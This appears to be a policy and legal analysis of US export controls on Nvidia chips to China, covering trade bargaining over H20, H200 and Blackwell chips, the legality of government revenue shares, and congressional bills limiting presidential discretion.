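The H20's role in the first exchange is somewhat uncertain. Bessent initially denied any direct trade, but in July 2025 he called the H20 a negotiating chip, and Lutnick tied it to the deal on magnets.

The table makes the bargaining look more productive than it was. Washington had imposed the limits on design software only weeks before it lifted them, and the Affiliates Rule was a month old when Trump suspended it. Beijing likewise suspended controls it had announced three weeks earlier. Each government was largely getting the other to remove its latest restriction. That was still useful, since carmakers had begun to run short of magnets, but it achieved much less than exchanging chips for lasting Chinese concessions would have.

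Washington seems to have got nothing from Beijing on the H200. The 25 percent payment comes from the American seller, Nvidia, though it may pass some of it on to buyers. China then held back imports. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told Khawam that refusing the chips was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Beijing may also have wanted to protect Huawei, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside.

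The opposing argument is that a president who can't concede may do better in a negotiation. The economist Thomas Schelling made this general point about bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If Beijing knows that Trump could later approve Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, it has a reason to turn down H200s now.

Suppose access to H200s is worth 40 to Beijing, access to Blackwells is worth 100, and waiting a year costs 10. Suppose also that buying H200s now would end its chance of getting Blackwells, while the H200 offer will still be open next year. If q is the chance that Trump gives way within the year:

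Buy now: 40

Wait: 100q + 40(1 − q) − 10 = 30 + 60q

Waiting is better for Beijing whenever q is above one in six. A statute that brought q close to zero would remove the reason to wait. That would help Washington only if it wanted Beijing to buy the H200s, and most supporters of the bill don't want that.

Trump's statements kept q well above zero. On the way to Busan he said he might discuss Blackwell chips with Xi, and afterwards he said he had not. He has since said repeatedly that China can't have the chips. The administration also shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, and Feith argues that if threats work, Beijing will presumably make more.

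A binding refusal also has a drawback. If China cuts off magnets and will accept only Blackwells in return, a president bound by statute has to find another concession or let factories close. But the April and June texts would have left Trump most of what the United States bargained with in 2025. He could still have lifted the limits on design software, suspended the Affiliates Rule or cut tariffs, and he could have offered H20s or H200s, subject to certification and notice. The bill would mainly have stopped him from offering Blackwell and its successors, which he says are not for sale.

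The need to bargain with China therefore favors a statutory threshold for the few products that the United States never intends to offer in negotiations, and flexibility for the Bureau of Industry and Security over the rest. It gives little reason for Congress to review each license. Such review would alert Beijing to a concession in advance and give Congress a chance to block it, but would not make a US refusal to sell more credible.

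When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to negotiate away export controls, and Warren argued that legislation should set chip policy. The White House replied that Biden had let critical technology flow abroad and that Trump ran the strictest control system in modern history. Schumer also said that Trump "could take action today" to keep advanced AI out of China, so he was evidently content with executive discretion if the president used it to tighten controls. Republicans who defend Trump's freedom to trade chips would probably object if a Democratic president offered Blackwell chips in exchange for a climate agreement.

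Beijing objected in July to writing the measures into the defense bill. Chow quoted a Chinese embassy spokesman warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. The objection is weak evidence of the measures' effect, because the embassy would probably have objected to any version.

### The government's share of the sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under its H20 licenses, so the government's share would have been about $9 million. The H200 arrangement raised the share to 25 percent. If all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October 2026 quarter had been H200s, the government's share would have been about $600 million. The government gets this money only if BIS grants the licenses, so it has a financial reason to approve sales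 it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

The 15 percent version had serious legal problems. ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The companies agreed to the payment to get licenses, and it is hard to see what else they were paying for, although a defender could call it a share of later sales, separate from the application.

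The Constitution also forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a port charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo, which had little to do with the port services the exporter used. A payment of 15 percent of revenue looks much the same. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, although a company facing the loss of a market has limited freedom to refuse. The clause also might not cover a chip that goes directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in Shanghai, because the chip doesn't leave from any American state.

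The 25 percent version is cleverer, because it is structured as an import tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing. The Constitution allows import duties, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In 1976 the Supreme Court read that section broadly enough to uphold fees on imported oil. But this tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mostly on chips that will soon be exported. A court could decide that it is an export tax collected on import, and Khawam notes that critics have questioned its legality.

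A court is unlikely to rule on the payments soon. Someone who sues has to show a concrete injury. The companies that pay are the obvious candidates, but they want the licenses, and a refund would be worth much less to Nvidia than the administration's goodwill. Taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government raises money, and individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a law they think the president has ignored. ECRA also exempts decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review. A company that refused to pay and lost its license would have the best case, but it would have to give up the sales first.

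The powers behind these arrangements reach well beyond chips. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that Commerce had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models.

A performance threshold wouldn't solve the problem of payments, because the government could still charge for every chip below it. Congress couldn't legalize an export tax, because the constitutional ban applies to Congress too. It could require Commerce to publish any payment linked to a license, or give competitors a right to sue. Republicans who accept a 25 percent charge on chips might want such a rule in case a Democratic president demands a share of oil exporters' revenue.

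### The parties and the date of the ban

Neither party has a single position. At a House hearing in January 2026, Democrats accused Trump of using the H200 as a bargaining chip in trade talks, while some Republicans argued that sales would keep China dependent on a second-tier American product, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the policy a strategic mistake. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, welcomed the rule but said its value depended on enforcement. Mast, who was already sponsoring the bill that would limit these sales, warned that China could overtake the United States if Nvidia sold to it freely, then defended the rule's safeguards against Democratic criticism.

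*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office, was already presenting the bill in July as Trump's own policy. That description is accurate for the ban on Blackwells but less accurate for the duty to justify H200 licenses to Congress.

The administration said less after January, and as of mid-July it had not publicly stated its views on the three chip bills, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item on the senator's website. It did object to other limits on the president in the defense bill. For example, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) opposed a 60-day notice requirement for changes to regional military commands, on the grounds that it infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. That argument would be much weaker for commercial chip sales, where the president's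 authority comes from Congress.

The same news item reported that senators had shortened the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. If Trump signs the bill in late December 2026, a two-year ban would run until about four weeks before his term ends on 20 January 2029. The 18-month ban could leave him almost seven months to offer Blackwells to Xi. Members who want to limit this president therefore have reason to restore the missing six months, but those who think no president should make the decision alone would need a ban that also covers the next one.
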